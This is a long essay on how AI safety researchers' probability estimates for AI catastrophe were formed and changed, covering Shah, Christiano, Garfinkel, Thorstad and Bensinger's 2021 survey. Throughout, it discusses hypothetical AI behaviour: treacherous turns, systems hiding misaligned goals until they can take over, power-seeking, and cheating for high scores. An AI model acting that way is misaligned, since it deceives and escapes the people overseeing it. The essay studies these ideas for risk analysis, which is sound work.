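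Gleave was also unconvinced by the classical argument. He doubted that an AI that started with no resources or legal protections could defeat humanity, and he saw little reason to expect a sudden jump, because he thought AI was advancing through more computing power rather than fundamental insights. One of his other reasons for working on safety, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation on AI risk with Adam Gleave* (2019), was that AI researchers were paying too little attention to building safe and reliable systems. That reason would apply even if he thought catastrophe was very unlikely.

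In his newsletter, Shah discussed four of the five conversations, leaving out the one with Davis, and found that all four men thought sudden jumps relatively unlikely. Hanson, an economist, said that many researchers were distancing themselves from the sudden-takeoff scenario and now compared AI to an employee who is much cleverer than the employer. He thought existing research found only limited losses even when the employee is cleverer. Shah strongly disagreed that losses are limited when the employee is perfectly rational, and said he had searched for supporting papers and not found many.

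### What Shah's 90% referred to

Bergal asked Shah how likely things were to go well by default. He first said 80 to 90%, worried that 90% was overconfident, and then said that it still felt more like 90%. The figure was his own impression, before adjusting for other researchers' views.

Shah's main reason for optimism was that a gradual takeoff would let people correct AI systems, and that researchers would do so properly. He added that the institutions building AI would be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. His second reason was that he expected more capable systems to be easier to understand, because they would learn concepts that humans also use. He gave the least weight to his doubt that future systems would consist of a goal attached to a separate, general intelligence, as many of the classical arguments assume.

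When he summarised the interview several months later, he shifted the emphasis slightly. He wrote that his optimism came mostly from expecting warning signs that AI researchers would not ignore and from thinking that the arguments for catastrophe were not watertight, and less from his more specific disagreements with the pessimists.

People have described the event behind the 90% in at least four ways.

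| Source of the description | What has a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| Bergal's question | Things go well by default, without more safety research by people like those in the room |
| Shah, later in the interview | Things are still fine if the AI safety field vanishes but its past work and conscientious AI researchers remain |
| AI Impacts' summary | Advanced AI does not cause human extinction by working against humans, without more effort from current longtermists |
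| Shah's newsletter | AI does not cause an existential catastrophe, without more effort from longtermists |

The differences are large. For example, a permanent dictatorship that relied on AI would count against the first and last descriptions but not the third. At Shah's request, AI Impacts added a note to the transcript saying he had considered only AI systems that pursue goals other than our own. When readers asked him which wording was right, he chose the one about extinction.

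In the same discussion, however, Shah said that, to be consistent, he could put the chance of such systems causing an existential catastrophe *without* extinction at no more than 10%. This follows only if his remaining 10% covers every existential catastrophe such systems might cause. If it covers only extinction, the other catastrophes fall within the 90% and could have a probability above 10%. So Shah may sometimes have had the broader event in mind.

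Shah also told readers not to take the number too seriously. He might have said 80% or 95% at another time of day or if the question had been worded slightly differently, though he doubted that he would have said 70% or 99%. The 80% to 95% range corresponds to a risk of 5% to 20%. If he had halved his estimate of the risk between two interviews, nobody could have distinguished the change from this variation.

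He gave as another reason for caution that his estimate differed greatly from the philosopher William MacAskill's, but after talking with MacAskill he thought that they agreed on most things and differed mainly in how they combined the considerations into one figure. He expected to agree with MacAskill more than with a random safety researcher who had also said 90%.

### How much the takeoff premise could change a total

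Shah's 70% is unusual because it shows how his estimate would change if he changed his mind about a single premise. He thought that if an AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, the comparison between humans and ants would be basically right. He trusted the 70% less than his other figures because he found it hard to imagine such a world.

If his 10% total risk and his 70% chance of doom given a sudden takeoff refer to the same event, he can have given a sudden takeoff a probability of at most about 14%, since 70% of 14% is about 10%. If he gave it 5%, it would account for 3.5 of the 10 percentage points.

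The next table shows the overall probability of catastrophe for someone who agreed with Shah about how dangerous a sudden takeoff would be but disagreed about how likely it is. The 5% risk under a gradual takeoff is a made-up figure for illustration.

| Probability that takeoff is sudden | Risk if sudden | Risk if gradual | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 5% | 57% |
| 50% | 70% | 5% | 38% |
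| 20% | 70% | 5% | 18% |
| 8% | 70% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who started in the first row and came to accept Christiano's view of takeoff could reasonably end in the last row, with less than a fifth of their original estimate. For someone who put the risk under a gradual takeoff at 50%, the total would fall only from 66% to about 52%. The effect of the takeoff critique therefore depends heavily on whether the reader also believes that people will notice problems and fix them.

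Shah himself is not known to have made that shift. In the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), he said that he had spent several years not really agreeing with the case for AI safety, partly because it seemed so far-fetched. He may have become more worried over time, and his estimate, which was low for the field, may never have been higher.

### Shah after 2019

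By November 2021 Shah was working on safety at DeepMind. He told the Future of Life Institute that he put the probability of human extinction from an intent alignment failure at 5%, or 10% if longtermists did nothing. An intent alignment failure occurs when an AI system is *trying* to do something its designers did not want. An AI that launches missiles because it mistakes the launch button for something harmless would not count.

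Shah's 10% matches his 2019 answer, which also assumed no further help from longtermists. The 5% includes whatever people will actually do to prevent extinction, so it does not show that his estimate had halved. Shah called both numbers cached answers, meaning figures he had settled on earlier. He said he would probably arrive at a different probability if he sat down and worked one out, but that he was "way too anchored on those previous estimates" to give a new one. We can therefore learn almost nothing from his public figures about whether his opinion changed over those two years.

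He gave a much higher range, 33% to 70%, for a world where literally no one addresses the problem. In this world developers train a language model on human feedback in the most obvious way, see that it is causing harm, and deploy it anyway. The range overlaps with his 70% for a sudden takeoff, and in both cases the system goes uncorrected, because people either have no time to correct it or do not try. This fits his claim that his optimism depended mainly on correction. But how much higher the risk would be is uncertain, since he doubted these figures more than any of his others.

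Shah was more confident that nobody knew advanced AI would be safe than he was in his numerical estimates. He said this uncertainty was enough to justify working on the problem. He also disagreed with people who put the probability of extinction above 90 or 95% if nobody acted.

Shah kept to this position in later interviews. In June 2023 he said in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI doomers and doubters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) that nobody had very compelling arguments that AI built with machine learning would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default. He still expected capabilities to improve continuously, but thought the pace would "feel crazy fast" to people living through it.

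In December 2025, Shah, who by then led the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, recorded another interview, which 80,000 Hours published in 2026. He considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but did not expect it by default. When the host asked why, he gave reasons but no percentage. One was that every argument for expecting misalignment had significant holes. For example, developers might well accidentally train systems to be deceptive, but they train them on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. He thought such training would more naturally produce a system that cheats for a high score at the end of the week than one with a long-term plan to take over the world. He could not rule out that short-term deception would grow into long-term deception.

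His other reason, which he had also given in 2019, was that people will see many of the problems in advance and deal with them. He now stated the main weakness of this argument more precisely. At some point AI systems become strong enough to take over, and a system that recognises this point could wait for it. Safety methods that developers have tested only on weaker systems must then work on stronger ones. A gradual takeoff gives people more practice before that point, but they still have to pass it, and they may be unable to correct a failure that happens afterwards.

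Shah was also not much reassured by the good behaviour of the models of 2025. His original worry was about systems whose reasoning people could not follow, and those models were not yet capable enough to pose that problem. Early systems may therefore fail in different ways from later ones, which limits how much anyone can learn from small early failures. He still thought researchers could make progress in advance on underlying difficulties such as overseeing AI systems and understanding how they work.

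He told the host, Robert Wiblin, that AI development had been fairly smooth and that an unexpected leap in capability from one model to the next was unlikely. He was less sure that behaviour would change smoothly, because a model's tendency to do harmful things depends on details of its final training, and small changes there could make one model considerably worse than the last. Alignment could therefore change abruptly even while capabilities advanced gradually, which would weaken the fourth step of his 2019 argument, that a fix will carry over to the next system.

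Shah expected that if AI systems began to do AI research themselves, progress would remain smooth relative to the computing power and labour put into it, but would become very fast in calendar time. He thought it would probably take years, not months, to go from the first automated researchers to a full explosion in capabilities. His argument for correction depends on that estimate being roughly right, because people need calendar time to investigate failures and agree on remedies.

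### Christiano's estimates from 2019 to 2023

Christiano gave his 10% in August 2019, about a year and a half after *Takeoff speeds*. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he explained why he was more optimistic than researchers at MIRI. His first reason was a low prior, since few problems can each remove 10% of the future's expected value before almost none is left. A hundred such problems, each removing a tenth of what remained, would leave about one part in 38,000. He also expected developers to try to build AI that does what they want.

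Readers of Shah's summary found the prior odd. One imagined several dangers, each enough to ruin the future if nobody worked on it. The future could still go well if a separate group dealt with each danger, so the existence of many large risks does not show that any one is small. Christiano's prior also assumes that the future retains a good deal of value, which a pessimist could deny.

He then turned to the two main arguments for doom: the treacherous turn, and developers' lack of a precise definition of doing the right thing that they could select for. But he saw several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to avoid harm. There might be no real problem, people might solve it with a little effort, or they might agree not to build dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all of these to fail, so Soares's objection to multiplying many steps also applies here.

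Christiano also disagreed with MIRI about the evidence. According to *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), he saw no good evidence yet for confident pessimism, and so did not assume that people who were unworried in 2019 would stay unworried as AI approached human level. He expected to change his mind mainly by watching more powerful systems. A non-catastrophic treacherous turn would have made him more worried.

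In December 2021, Christiano gave a slightly higher range than in 2019. He guessed on the podcast AXRP that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He said that he did not sharply distinguish drastic from moderate losses, and often thought about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that would be lost. A loss of 10% in expectation could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half, so neither this range nor his 2019 figure is a probability of catastrophe.

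Christiano did give probabilities in April 2023, in a post called *My views on “doom”*. He separated AI takeover from other bad outcomes, and used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| ...by systems that humans build | 15% |
| ...by later systems that those AIs build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
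| ...because of a takeover | 11% |
| ...for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% consists of 22 points for takeover, 9 points for deaths from other causes, and 15 points for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia. More than half of it therefore comes from outcomes other than AI takeover. Half of the takeover probability, 11 of 22 points, is for scenarios in which most people survive.

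Christiano's earlier answers concerned misaligned AI, so the 22% chance of takeover he gave in 2023 is a better match for them than the 46%. Comparing the 46% with his 10% from 2019 makes him look almost five times as pessimistic as before. If a takeover destroys between half and all of the future's value, a 22% chance of one makes the future 11% to 22% worse in expectation. That is almost exactly the range he gave in 2021. It is somewhat above his 2019 figure, but he warned in the 2023 post that where he says 50% one day, he might say 33% or 66% on another.

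Nothing in Christiano's estimates indicates that his view of takeoff had lowered them. He had argued for a gradual takeoff before he gave any of them, so there is no earlier estimate to compare them with. In Shah's account of the 2019 interview, the 10% follows from the low prior and the saving throws, and Christiano gave no separate number for a sudden takeoff. He did not divide the 2023 probabilities by takeoff speed either. He also said that gradual progress is not clearly less dangerous, which suggests that he would not have expected the takeoff question to change his total very much.

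## Doubts about goal-directedness and value fragility, and the estimates of Garfinkel, Ngo and Grace

Researchers who argue from gradual takeoff accept that AI systems may acquire dangerous goals, but expect people to have time to correct them. Critics who question goal-directedness and value fragility doubt that the goals will be so dangerous. Garfinkel is one of the few critics who also said how much his own estimate of the probability of catastrophe had changed.

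### Whether capable AI will pursue goals at all

The coherence arguments for goal-directedness begin with someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples. If he has a pear, he would pay a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a pear, which leaves him with a pear again and three pence less. Decision theorists have proved that an agent who avoids every loss of this kind acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of its scores for possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A very capable AI would not waste resources, so on this argument it will maximise some utility function, and most such maximisers have reason to gather power.

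Shah's objection in 2018 was that the theorems prove much less than this:

1. They show that a coherent agent maximises *some* utility function.
2. Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Take a robot that only twitches. Give a score of 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The robot now achieves the highest possible score.
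3. The theorems therefore cannot distinguish the twitching robot from one that plans to take over the world.
4. Anyone who expects AI to pursue dangerous goals needs a further reason.

Grace replied in 2021 that a system with inconsistent preferences about outcomes in the world will keep losing things it values. The system or its developers then have a reason to remove the inconsistency, which makes the system better at pursuing its goals. This is a strong reply because developers want systems that achieve things, and nobody will pay for ones that don't. But this pressure towards consistency acts only on systems that already have goals of some kind, and it may be weak. Grace pointed out in 2022 that repairing one inconsistency can create another, so a system could keep changing without getting closer to a single consistent goal.

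In 2019, Drexler proposed a way AI could become very capable without such goals. Developers usually build a system for one kind of job, such as translating documents or designing circuits, and give it limited time and computing power for each task. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of these services could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including research on better AI, without any single service needing long-term plans for the world.

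The best reply is that something has to direct all these services. In the 2020 online discussion of Garfinkel's podcast interview, a reader named Elliot argued that if people are directing a collection of narrow systems, replacing them with something faster and more intelligent would make the collection more effective, so competition would favour whoever did this. Garfinkel found this plausible but was not sure. He could imagine a system that was good at managing the training of other systems, for example by deciding how much computing power each should get, but could do little else.

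Ngo's 2020 restatement of the case for risk does not depend on coherence theorems. He argued that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that those goals will conflict with human ones, and that the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. He treated agency as a set of traits, such as planning and choosing actions for their large-scale consequences, that a system can have to different degrees. Training could produce these traits because they help AIs do the work people reward. This is the further reason Shah asked for, but the case still depends on AI being goal-directed. Ngo judged each of his four claims on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and he was least confident in the one about large-scale goals.

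### From useful goals to a takeover

Even if AI systems pursue goals, they may not pursue power. Garfinkel accepts instrumental convergence, the premise that power helps with almost any goal, but doubts that we can infer much from it about the systems people will build. In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, an interview from around the time of GPT-4's release in 2023, he compared the premise to the observation that most possible designs for an aeroplane have some of the windows open. Engineers do not choose designs at random, so that observation is no reason to expect open windows on a real aeroplane.

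He also described someone training a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track. Most possible preferences about where to end up would take the train past the fork, because most destinations lie beyond it. Adding a million more forks, with tracks to Antarctica and into space, would make that majority even larger, but it would not make the train any harder to train.

David Thorstad, the most optimistic of Carlsmith's reviewers, developed a similar objection at length in June 2026. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

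- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

The argument for catastrophe needs the last of these, but most of the support is for the first. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI might want power but care more about other things.

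Some researchers have tried to establish instrumental convergence mathematically. Most of their theorems build on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, a far-sighted agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in whichever of three other states it likes best. If the four states all have different rewards, shutdown ranks highest in a quarter of the possible orderings, so the agent stays on in the other three quarters. With 99 other states, it would stay on in 99% of the orderings. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

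Thorstad objects that the theorem is about keeping options open, and that an agent could do this without disempowering anyone. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even remove options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states, in each of which the agent counts sheep, and three states lie outside it. By the same counting, the agent will choose to count sheep in 97% of the orders. If this would work on a real AI, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it would fail, because a sensible agent would see that the 97 states are much alike and value them similarly, counting states provides little evidence about shutdown either.

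He also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do if someone shuffled them matters little. The strongest reply is that training may not settle which values it has. In Hear This Idea, Garfinkel described two systems that could result from penalising violence and deception whenever they appear. One does not do violent things, while the other makes a treacherous turn, attacking once nobody can stop it. They behave identically throughout training, because nobody can safely test what a system would do with a real chance to take over the world. Goals that fit the training equally well could therefore lead to different behaviour in the situation that matters most, so how many of those goals favour power becomes relevant again.

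Garfinkel thought people underrate the case for the harmless outcome, though he would not recommend relying on it. He added that a system waiting to attack might never get a good opportunity, especially if people had other AI systems to help them.

Thorstad expects training on a wide range of situations to rule out most very bad goals. He concedes that simple systems go wrong in odd ways. One agent, rewarded when it saw few dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Modern language models understand much more about what people want. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands ordinary morality, but weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do, because a system waiting to attack would give the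 same answer.

Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. That falls well short of showing that catastrophe is very unlikely, and his answers to Carlsmith's questions, which multiply to 0.00002%, need further support. Garfinkel made the related point that someone who starts with a 50% probability of catastrophe and finds holes in the arguments may stay near 50%, while someone who starts at 0.1% should become somewhat more worried just because the arguments are better than those for most supposed dangers.

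### Whether a small error would ruin the future

Yudkowsky's best-known example of value fragility is boredom. An AI that had every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and fill the universe with copies of it. Whether such an omission is disastrous depends on how the things people value combine.

Suppose people value ten things equally, and an AI with a fixed stock of resources cares about only nine of them and spends nothing on the tenth. If each thing adds to the total value in proportion to the square root of the resources spent on it, the AI's future is worth about 95% of the best possible one. If the ten values are multiplied together instead, the AI's future is worth nothing. The fragility premise requires something close to multiplication, at least for the values that an AI is likely to miss.

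In her 2022 counterarguments, Grace gave several reasons to doubt the premise. People already differ in their values, and few think a future shaped by someone else's values would be worthless. If an AI's values differ from ours only about as much as ours differ from each other's, the result may be tolerable. Machine learning is also good at capturing things that nobody can define. No one can write down exactly what a human face looks like, yet image generators make convincing faces without leaving out the nose. And an AI might care only about the near future, so it would gain little from taking over the world.

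The strongest reply is that these examples involve little optimisation. No human has ever had the power to remake the whole world to suit slightly unusual values. An image generator produces a *typical* face. If someone instead searches for the image that a face-recognition program scores highest, the result may not look like a face at all, because the search exploits the program's small errors. Very capable AI would be dangerous in this way if it searched for the highest-scoring future, and much less so if it behaved like the generator. So people who doubt that AI will be strongly goal-directed have some reason to doubt value fragility too.

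Garfinkel also disputed the premise, arguing that machine learning develops capabilities and goals together. In the classical story, the machine becomes superintelligent before someone gives it a goal, so a mistake in the goal does its damage immediately. But a house-cleaning robot trained purely to minimise dust would visibly misbehave long before it could take over the world, and probably before it could open a door. Hand-written goals would fail so plainly at complicated jobs like city planning that developers would need better methods, probably ones that learn what people prefer, before they could automate those jobs.

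On this view, an accidental catastrophe happens only if methods that seem promising still produce murderous systems and nobody notices a serious fault until such a system exists. Garfinkel doubted both. He thought a method for learning human preferences would have to be terrible to result in anything like mass murder, and like Shah, he expected people to notice failed attempts at deception early on.

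Elliot objected that training could not rule out a treacherous turn, because being the most powerful agent on Earth is unlike any situation in which people could train an AI. Garfinkel conceded that arguments about mesa-optimisation might count against his first doubt. In mesa-optimisation, training produces a system with its own goals, which differ from those the training rewarded. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who want many other things. One commenter called the mesa-optimisation argument the best current case for risk from misaligned AI, but admitted that nobody had yet worked it out in much detail.

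Garfinkel acknowledged that his other doubt, about whether faults would go unnoticed, depended on his expectation of gradual progress. He was imagining countless training runs over several years, and he thought the risk would be higher if progress came in jumps. The premises of the classical argument are therefore partly linked. A researcher persuaded that takeoff will be sudden should also give less weight to Garfinkel's case against value fragility, because it relies on people having time to notice faults.

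Another reader doubted that goals and capabilities develop together, citing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a counterexample. He added that if they do, this could be worse, because developers might know exactly which goal they wanted but be unable to build a system that had it. Garfinkel answered that no sane person would deploy a system they knew to be so dangerous. He could think of two main ways such systems might still cause extinction, though he thought neither very likely: a state might keep one as a doomsday weapon, or a group that wanted to destroy the world might build one. His answer works only if the danger is obvious beforehand, which Elliot had questioned.

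### Garfinkel's estimates

In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel explained why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. The interview came out in July 2020, about a year after it was recorded, so he had lost confidence in the argument by about 2019.

In the question session that followed, someone asked Garfinkel for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. He gave 0.1% to 1%. Another reader recalled him saying in the podcast that his estimate had fallen by "an order of magnitude", and inferred that it had once been 1% to 10%. The same reader suggested, as a rule of thumb, a probability of about 10% for someone convinced by the classical arguments and about 1% for someone who rejects them but still expects very powerful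 AI this century. Garfinkel called the numbers reasonable and "roughly my own credences".

The lower number was therefore his estimate in 2020, and it was the top of his range. The higher number is at most what he used to believe. He did not supply it himself, and in the same session he said he was "a bit fuzzy" on what his views had been a few years earlier. The exchange is still the clearest statement by any of these critics that losing confidence in the classical argument went with a large drop in the total estimate.

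The drop seems to reflect a lower estimate of AI risk overall, rather than a shift from one AI cause to another. The question covered catastrophe from *any* AI cause, so if Garfinkel had only moved the risk from a sudden takeover to war or misuse of AI, his answer should have stayed near its old level. He also did not become more worried about risks unrelated to AI. He said he would probably give lower numbers than the philosopher Toby Ord for the other dangers that humans create. A reader asked which routes to catastrophe made up the remaining 0.1% to 1%, but the thread contains no answer.

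Garfinkel also thought that fully accepting the classical arguments might justify a probability of catastrophe well above 10%, so someone at 10% had perhaps never been fully convinced. How far a critique should lower a person's estimate depends on how much confidence they had in the argument to begin with.

He still considered AI safety and governance high priorities, and said that even a probability of 0.1% to 1% was more than enough to justify a lot of work. A 0.1% chance of everyone alive dying would amount to nearly eight million expected deaths. He also thought the attention the problem received in 2017 may not have been excessive, because so few people were working on it, even if the reasons for that attention were partly wrong.

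His estimate later rose. When he reviewed Carlsmith's report, he already put the total risk at a couple of per cent. By the time of the Hear This Idea interview, he had been estimating the risk over the rest of the century at "low to mid single digits" for about six months.

| When | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before his doubts, as a reader inferred in 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 1% to 10% |
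| 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any AI cause in the next century | 0.1% to 1% |
| Around 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by the end of the century | Low to mid single digits, in per cent |

The change is probably real. The later question had a slightly earlier deadline, which should have lowered the answer, and elsewhere in the interview he gave about the same range for unsafe AI systems alone. But he said his method was too loose for the exact deadline to matter, and that nobody should hold such numbers firmly. When he gave the new range, he did not attribute the change to any argument or event.

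In the same interview he said that he still put little weight on the old arguments, and he criticised the idea that an AI would become vastly more capable in about a day by rewriting its own code. Machine-learning systems mostly improve through large amounts of data and computing power over a long period, and the code matters less. He thought newer arguments had filled some of the gaps but were not very strong.

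Garfinkel compared the state of the debate to a worry about bees. Someone hears that bees pollinate crops and are dying at an alarming rate, and becomes concerned, but later relaxes on learning that most food does not depend on bees. Garfinkel suspected that people thinking about AI were still at the worrying stage, and that closer study would probably reassure them. But he gave perhaps a 10% chance that it would instead show the arguments to be very strong.

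That 10% could account for most of his estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of catastrophe is 40% if the case for high risk is sound and 0.5% if it is not.

| Chance that the case for high risk is sound | Total probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0.9% |

With these numbers, someone could move from Garfinkel's 2020 range to his 2023 range by raising the chance that the case is sound from 1% to 10%. That person could fairly call the arguments weak in both years, so a researcher's verdict on the arguments is a poor guide to his estimate of the risk.

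His reason for prioritizing safety work had also developed. He now thought several other harms from AI were more likely than a catastrophe from unsafe systems. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that democracy would suffer once machines could do people's jobs and enforce the law. But he saw no clear way to prevent that, whereas more safety research and less hurried releases could plausibly make the difference between safe and unsafe AI. He therefore considered safety the top priority for people concerned with AI's lasting effects.

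### What Ngo and Grace said about probability

Neither Ngo nor Grace appears to have published a dated probability of catastrophe between 2018 and 2022 with an explanation of what had changed it. In his 2020 restatement, Ngo ranks his confidence in its four claims but gives no overall figure. His doubt about large-scale goals is compatible with a probability of either 5% or 50%. Thorstad's paper cites a later paper by Ngo and the philosopher Adam Bales as a leading source for the view that AI systems may acquire misaligned goals and hide them, so Ngo had not simply abandoned the classical concern.

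Grace came closer to an estimate in 2022. After setting out her counterarguments, she concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, because enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. This rules out a figure like 95% but almost nothing lower. She called her conclusion a guess and did not say whether she had been more worried before, so her essay does not show whether the criticisms changed her mind.

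### Whether other researchers had moved too

Garfinkel believed that many people in the field had changed their views in the same direction as he had. He remembered a feeling, a few years before 2020, that the risk was very high, that advanced AI would probably come soon and suddenly, and that all the criticisms were weak. Some people had wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long to be useful. By 2020, he thought, the average researcher was less inclined to expect a sudden jump and the mood was less gloomy.

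He did not think new evidence could fully explain this. Many of the arguments for gradual progress could have appeared ten years earlier, and some had. Machine learning had also largely replaced older approaches to AI by the time Bostrom's book came out. So he suspected the field had made a mistake in how it formed its opinions, either before the change or during it.

Another commenter, who had been discussing AI risk with researchers since 2016, remembered it differently. In the summer of 2017 he had heard people at leading organisations say that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. Most of the people he knew who had a considered view of the probability of doom in 2017 still held roughly the same view in 2020. He thought the main change was that younger people who tended to agree with Christiano had joined the field. Shah replied that his experience was closer to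 Garfinkel's, and corrected the suggestion that he, Christiano and Gleave had come to the field from machine learning.

The two accounts have different implications for an average. If ten researchers each put the risk at 30% and ten newcomers arrive who each put it at 5%, the average falls from 30% to 17.5% even though nobody has changed their mind.

Garfinkel also reported that the safety researchers he spoke to seldom disagreed when he pointed out problems with the classical arguments. Most of them already worried about something else, such as mesa-optimisation or the slow loss of control that Christiano had described. He believed that the classical arguments had more influence outside the core of the field, on people choosing careers or causes to support. If he was right, his criticism would have had little effect on many specialists' estimates by 2020, because they no longer depended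 on those arguments. He warned that the researchers he knew were not a random sample.

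## How high and how far apart the estimates were: Bensinger's 2021 survey and its comparisons

Garfinkel and the commenter who remembered the field's mood differently both relied on the researchers they happened to know. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed a larger group and published the answers in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021).

The idea for the survey came from the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post in which Carlsmith shared his draft. Bensinger repeated a claim he had made in 2017 about how worried most safety researchers were. Another commenter offered to bet against it, and Bensinger then wrote to Shah about possibly checking the claim with a survey.

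### Two questions and 44 replies

Bensinger sent the survey to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Open Philanthropy to pass it on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics. About 117 people received it and 44 replied, a response rate of about 38%. The survey had two main questions, neither with a time limit:

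- *The research question*: how likely is it that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity does too little technical AI safety research?
- *The misalignment question*: how likely is the same loss because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended?

For the research question, Bensinger asked people to compare our future with one in which, for example, ten thousand top researchers work on safety for 200 years before advanced AI arrives. Someone who thinks even this much research might fail, or that developers might ignore its results, can give a lower answer to the research question than to the misalignment question.

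The mean answers were about 30% for the research question and 40% for the misalignment question. The medians were 20% and 30%. These figures cover 43 people and exclude one respondent who gave only ranges.

The respondents' estimates varied widely, which the averages don't show. In the anonymised answers that Bensinger published, 9 of the 43 respondents answered the misalignment question with 10% or less, and 18 answered with 50% or more. Only three gave an answer between 30% and 50%, so few respondents were close to the mean of 40%. The table shows eight of the answer pairs.

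| Research question | Misalignment question | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 2% | OpenAI |
| 5% | 6% | Open Philanthropy |
| 10% | 10% | FHI |
| 10% | 50% | FHI |
| 20% | 40% | FHI |
| 20% | 90% | None given |
| 68% | 63% | CHAI |
| 98% | 96% | MIRI |

The OpenAI researcher in the first row was about 94% sure that humans would build artificial general intelligence, so this person gave low answers because they expected such AI to turn out well. By contrast, some of Carlsmith's more optimistic reviewers doubted that dangerous systems would arrive by 2070.

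### Differences between organisations

Twenty-seven respondents named their employer.

| Affiliation | Replies | Median, research question | Median, misalignment question | Lowest and highest, misalignment question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 66% to 98% |
| CHAI | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15% to 63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 18% | 43% | 6% to 50% |
| FHI | 10 | 10% | 15% | 10% to 56% |
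| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 26% | 2% to 30% |
| None given | 16 | 20% | 35% | 3% to 95% |

The least worried MIRI respondent gave a higher answer to the misalignment question than anyone who named a different organisation. The groups are tiny, and the CHAI median is the midpoint between two people's differing answers. But the gap between MIRI and everyone else is too large for one or two unusual replies to explain.

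Estimates also varied with the kind of work people did. Technical safety researchers gave a median of 40% for the misalignment question, or 30% without the MIRI staff. The ten people who had worked only on governance or strategy gave a median of about 17%. Critics such as Garfinkel worked mostly on governance, so part of the difference between them and the technical researchers may predate the criticism.

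### Disagreement about the risk and about the question

Many respondents explained how they had understood the questions, and a few gave the number they would have chosen on another reading.

| Question | Answer given | Answer on another reading | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50% | 15% | Leaves out futures that fall short only because AI never becomes capable enough |
| Misalignment | 56% | 38% | Counts any departure from what the deployers wanted, including departures that do good |
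| Misalignment | 96% | 85% | Does not count a disaster as unintended if the deployers did not care what happened |
| Research | 15% | 30% | The researchers build the AI themselves and do not just hand over instructions |

These changes are large enough that the respondent in the first row could have moved from well above the median to well below it without changing any belief about AI. Another respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, could not tell whether a drastically less valuable future meant a ruined world or a wonderful one that could have been far better, and tried to choose a number between the two readings.

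Still, different readings of the question cannot explain the whole spread. The MIRI researcher who answered 96% would have answered 85% on the alternative reading, and the OpenAI researcher who answered 2% expressed no doubt about the wording, so these two disagreed about the risk itself.

The gap between someone's two answers can also show what worried them. The person who gave 20% and 90% thought humanity needed to do much more than technical research. A MIRI researcher who gave 26% and 66% worried that developers might apply a solution badly, that safe systems might always be less capable and lose out to unsafe ones, or that the problem might have no solution. One researcher gave the research question the higher number, 10% against 5%, because such a huge research effort might also prevent failures of coordination such as nuclear war.

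Respondents often warned that their numbers were unstable. The CHAI researcher who answered 68% and 63% said that a few more hours of thought, or a different mood, could easily change those numbers by tens of percentage points. The respondent who gave ranges, 10% to 50% and 10% to 90%, did so because their single-figure estimates kept changing. In 2023 a commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* doubted that being willing to give a probability in a survey was much evidence of a stable belief.

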